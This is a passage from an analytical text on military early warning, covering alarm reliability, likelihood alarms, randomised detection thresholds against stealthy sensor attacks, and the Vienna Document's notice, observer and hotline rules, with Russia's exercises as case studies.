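
A defender can also improve the alarm itself. In 1995 Bliss, Dunn and Fuller tested two ways of reversing the cry-wolf effect, using three groups of 20 people. People responded more often when the researchers made the alarms more urgent, and also when the researchers overstated the alarms' reliability.

The second method relies on a lie that probably would not last. Suppose a government tells its border commanders that one alarm in five is real, when the true figure is one in twenty. If one in five were real, the chance of twenty false alarms in a row would be only about 1 percent (0.8²⁰). At the true rate it is about 36 percent (0.95²⁰), so the commanders may well find out. They would then have reason to doubt the next accurate warning.

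The lie also does harm while it works, because commanders who believe it will spend money responding to alarms that aren't worth answering. They can't correct the mistake because they have the wrong figure. A higher response rate is an improvement only if people were responding too little, and many students in the chemical-plant experiments were not.

An alarm can be urgent without being deceptive, but urgency loses its effect if every alarm is urgent. It is more useful if it varies with the evidence. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood alarms", which show the operator roughly how probable the danger is instead of being either on or off.

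The warning staff could do this with information they already have. Of their 108 alarms, 18 met the stricter standard, and six of those were true. Only three of the other 90 were true. If the staff label alarms that meet the standard "likely" and the rest "possible", the defender can call up its reserves for the likely alarms and only disperse aircraft for the possible ones. The call-ups alone produce the net gain of 102 calculated earlier. Dispersing aircraft for the possible alarms costs another 9 and prevents losses of 15, which raises the gain to 108.

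The labels have to be accurate, which takes practice on cases with known outcomes. Xu and Sankar's system also gives a likelihood, and on recordings not used to train it, its figures differed from the actual frequency by about 3 percentage points on average. They could check this because cars pass junctions all day. A country may see one invasion in a generation, so an official who puts the risk at 10 percent has hardly any past outcomes to check that estimate against. The neighbour can also change its behaviour once it knows how the staff reach their estimates.

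### Thresholds the attacker cannot know

An attacker who knows an alarm's threshold can stay just below it. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, propose changing the threshold at random. In their model, an industrial plant's sensors report over a network, and a detector compares each reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds the threshold. The attacker can falsify the readings and knows how the plant and the detector work. It also knows which thresholds the defender might use, but not which one is in force.

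They treat each period between changes as a Bayesian game, meaning a game in which a player is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. The defender has a probability for each type of attacker, including one that wants nothing, which stands for there being no attacker at all. An attacker that sets off the alarm gets nothing. The defender's cost is

c_F/τ + the attacker's gain,

where τ is the average time between false alarms and c_F sets how expensive they are. A higher threshold lengthens τ but leaves the attacker more room.

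For example, suppose a defender can choose between two alarm thresholds. It loses 3 per period to false alarms with the sensitive threshold and 1 with the relaxed one. The attacker gains 4 from the defender with a small attack, which goes undetected under either threshold, and 10 with a large attack, which goes undetected only under the relaxed one. If the attacker knows the defender uses the sensitive threshold, it will choose the small attack, and the defender will lose 3 + 4 = 7. If it knows the defender uses the relaxed threshold, it will choose the large attack, and the defender will lose 1 + 10 = 11.

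If the defender instead uses the sensitive threshold at random 60 percent of the time, a large attack succeeds 40 percent of the time and gains the attacker 4 on average, no more than a small one. The attacker does no better than against a permanently sensitive detector, but the defender loses 2.2 to false alarms instead of 3, so its total loss falls from 7 to 6.2. In equilibrium, the attacker makes the large attack one time in five, so the defender expects the same loss from either threshold.

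Randomising isn't always worthwhile. If the chance that an attacker is present falls below 20 percent, the average damage would be less than 2 even if the attacker always tried the large attack. The sensitive threshold costs 2 more than the relaxed one, so the defender should always use the relaxed one. Umsonst and colleagues derive the general condition under which mixing is worthwhile, and show that linear programming, a standard method, can find the best mix. They tried the method numerically on a model of four connected water tanks.

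A defender at a border could randomly vary how large an exercise has to be before it takes its first precautions. A neighbour could then no longer enlarge its exercises to just under a known limit. But the model assumes that each attack ends before the threshold next changes, and conditioning takes much longer than the time between changes. Random thresholds also don't stop an adaptive baseline from drifting, so the detector still needs a fixed reference. And the defender will sometimes move its aircraft for no reason the neighbour can see, which may alarm a neighbour that had no plan to attack.

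### Notice, observers and hotlines

Rules about exercises can make them less frightening and easier to check. Europe's most detailed rules are in the Vienna Document, which the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. All 57 OSCE states are politically committed to it, but it is not a treaty.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state must give the others 42 days' notice of any activity that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. It must also invite observers if the activity involves at least 13,000 troops, or 3,500 if they land from the sea or by air. States also exchange data on their forces every year and accept up to three inspections. A worried state can ask another to explain an unusual movement, and can call a meeting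 if the answer doesn't satisfy it. The rules mainly cover ground forces, so even if Asia had a similar agreement, it would not cover most of a naval build-up like China's in November 2026.

When a state gives notice of an exercise, the defender can compare the announced size, place and end date with what it sees. The Vienna Document also limits the repetition that conditioning depends on by allowing each state only one military activity of more than 40,000 troops in three years.

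Russia found ways around these rules long before 2022. For Zapad-2017, a joint exercise with Belarus, the declared total was 12,700 troops, just under the level that requires observers. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* put the real number at 65,000 to 70,000. Part of the gap depends on what counts as one exercise. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Russia held simultaneous exercises nearby and said they fell under separate commands. The exercise officially ran from 14 to 20 September, but signs near the border warned residents to keep away from early August until the end of September. No attack followed, so hiding the size of an exercise doesn't prove that an attack is coming.

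States can also avoid giving notice by holding snap exercises. The Vienna Document waives its 42-day notice requirement for exercises that surprise the troops taking part, and ECFR's *Rehearsals for war* argues that Russia increasingly used them for this purpose. In February 2014, Russia ordered a snap exercise involving about 150,000 troops while its forces were seizing Crimea.

The right to ask for an explanation also proved weak. Ukraine used it in April 2021, Russia skipped the meeting, and no invasion followed. When Ukraine asked again in February 2022, Russia missed the 48-hour deadline, skipped the meeting on 15 February and invaded nine days later. Because Russia had already refused once without attacking, Ukraine could infer less from the second refusal than it could have from a first.

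Russia permanently withdrew from the Vienna Document in March 2022, but most other members still carry out inspections, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). In March 2023 a Russian diplomat told TASS that Moscow would not hand over military data because other countries had stopped meeting their obligations and Ukraine's army might use the data. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, found that since March 2022 no state had used the procedure for questioning unusual activity. A revival looks distant, since Russia's chief negotiator in Vienna questioned in December 2026 whether the OSCE should have any role in future arms control, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

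Hotlines can still work between governments that agree on very little. A reassuring message proves little about intentions, but it can help when something has gone wrong and neither side wants a war. Graef describes how, in September 2022, a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at a British reconnaissance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction. NATO and Russia had cut most of their remaining military channels earlier that year.

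A message also has to reach the person watching the screen. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

### When protection looks like a threat

Visible readiness can deter an attacker, but it can also frighten a vulnerable neighbour into striking first. Rules that trigger precautions automatically add to the danger if both sides have them, because one side's precaution can set off the other's. Dispersing aircraft is a fairly safe step to automate, but ministers should probably decide for themselves whether to send armoured divisions to the border.

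The defender can also tell other states about its own precautions. In February 2025 Belarus told other states the purpose, timing and size of a snap readiness check while it was under way, according to BelTA's *Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness* (2025). If a defender announces that it is calling up 20,000 reservists for two weeks, its neighbour can check whether the call-up stays within those limits. But the announcement also gives an attacker useful information. Ukraine announced in November 2022 that it would not share its annual military data. It was under invasion and had good reason not to publish details of its army.

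Notice from the neighbour creates the opposite problem, because an announced exercise can hide an attack. Suppose 1 percent of large troop movements lead to an attack, and peaceful states announce 95 percent of their movements while attackers announce only half. The chance of attack is then about 0.5 percent after an announced movement and about 9 percent after an unannounced one, and 9 percent is enough to justify a call-up. But if attackers see that notice reassures defenders, they will give it as often as peaceful states do. Both figures then return to 1 percent, and the defender learns nothing from the notice itself.

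Notice of an exercise is still useful if observers can check it. Belarus invited observers from every Vienna Document state to Zapad-2025, according to BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry* (2025). Observers can count vehicles and look for live ammunition and full field hospitals, but only where the host takes them. The Congressional Research Service's *Zapad-2025* (2025) found outside opinion divided on whether the exercise was a threat. Poland closed its border with Belarus for nearly two weeks, and no attack came.
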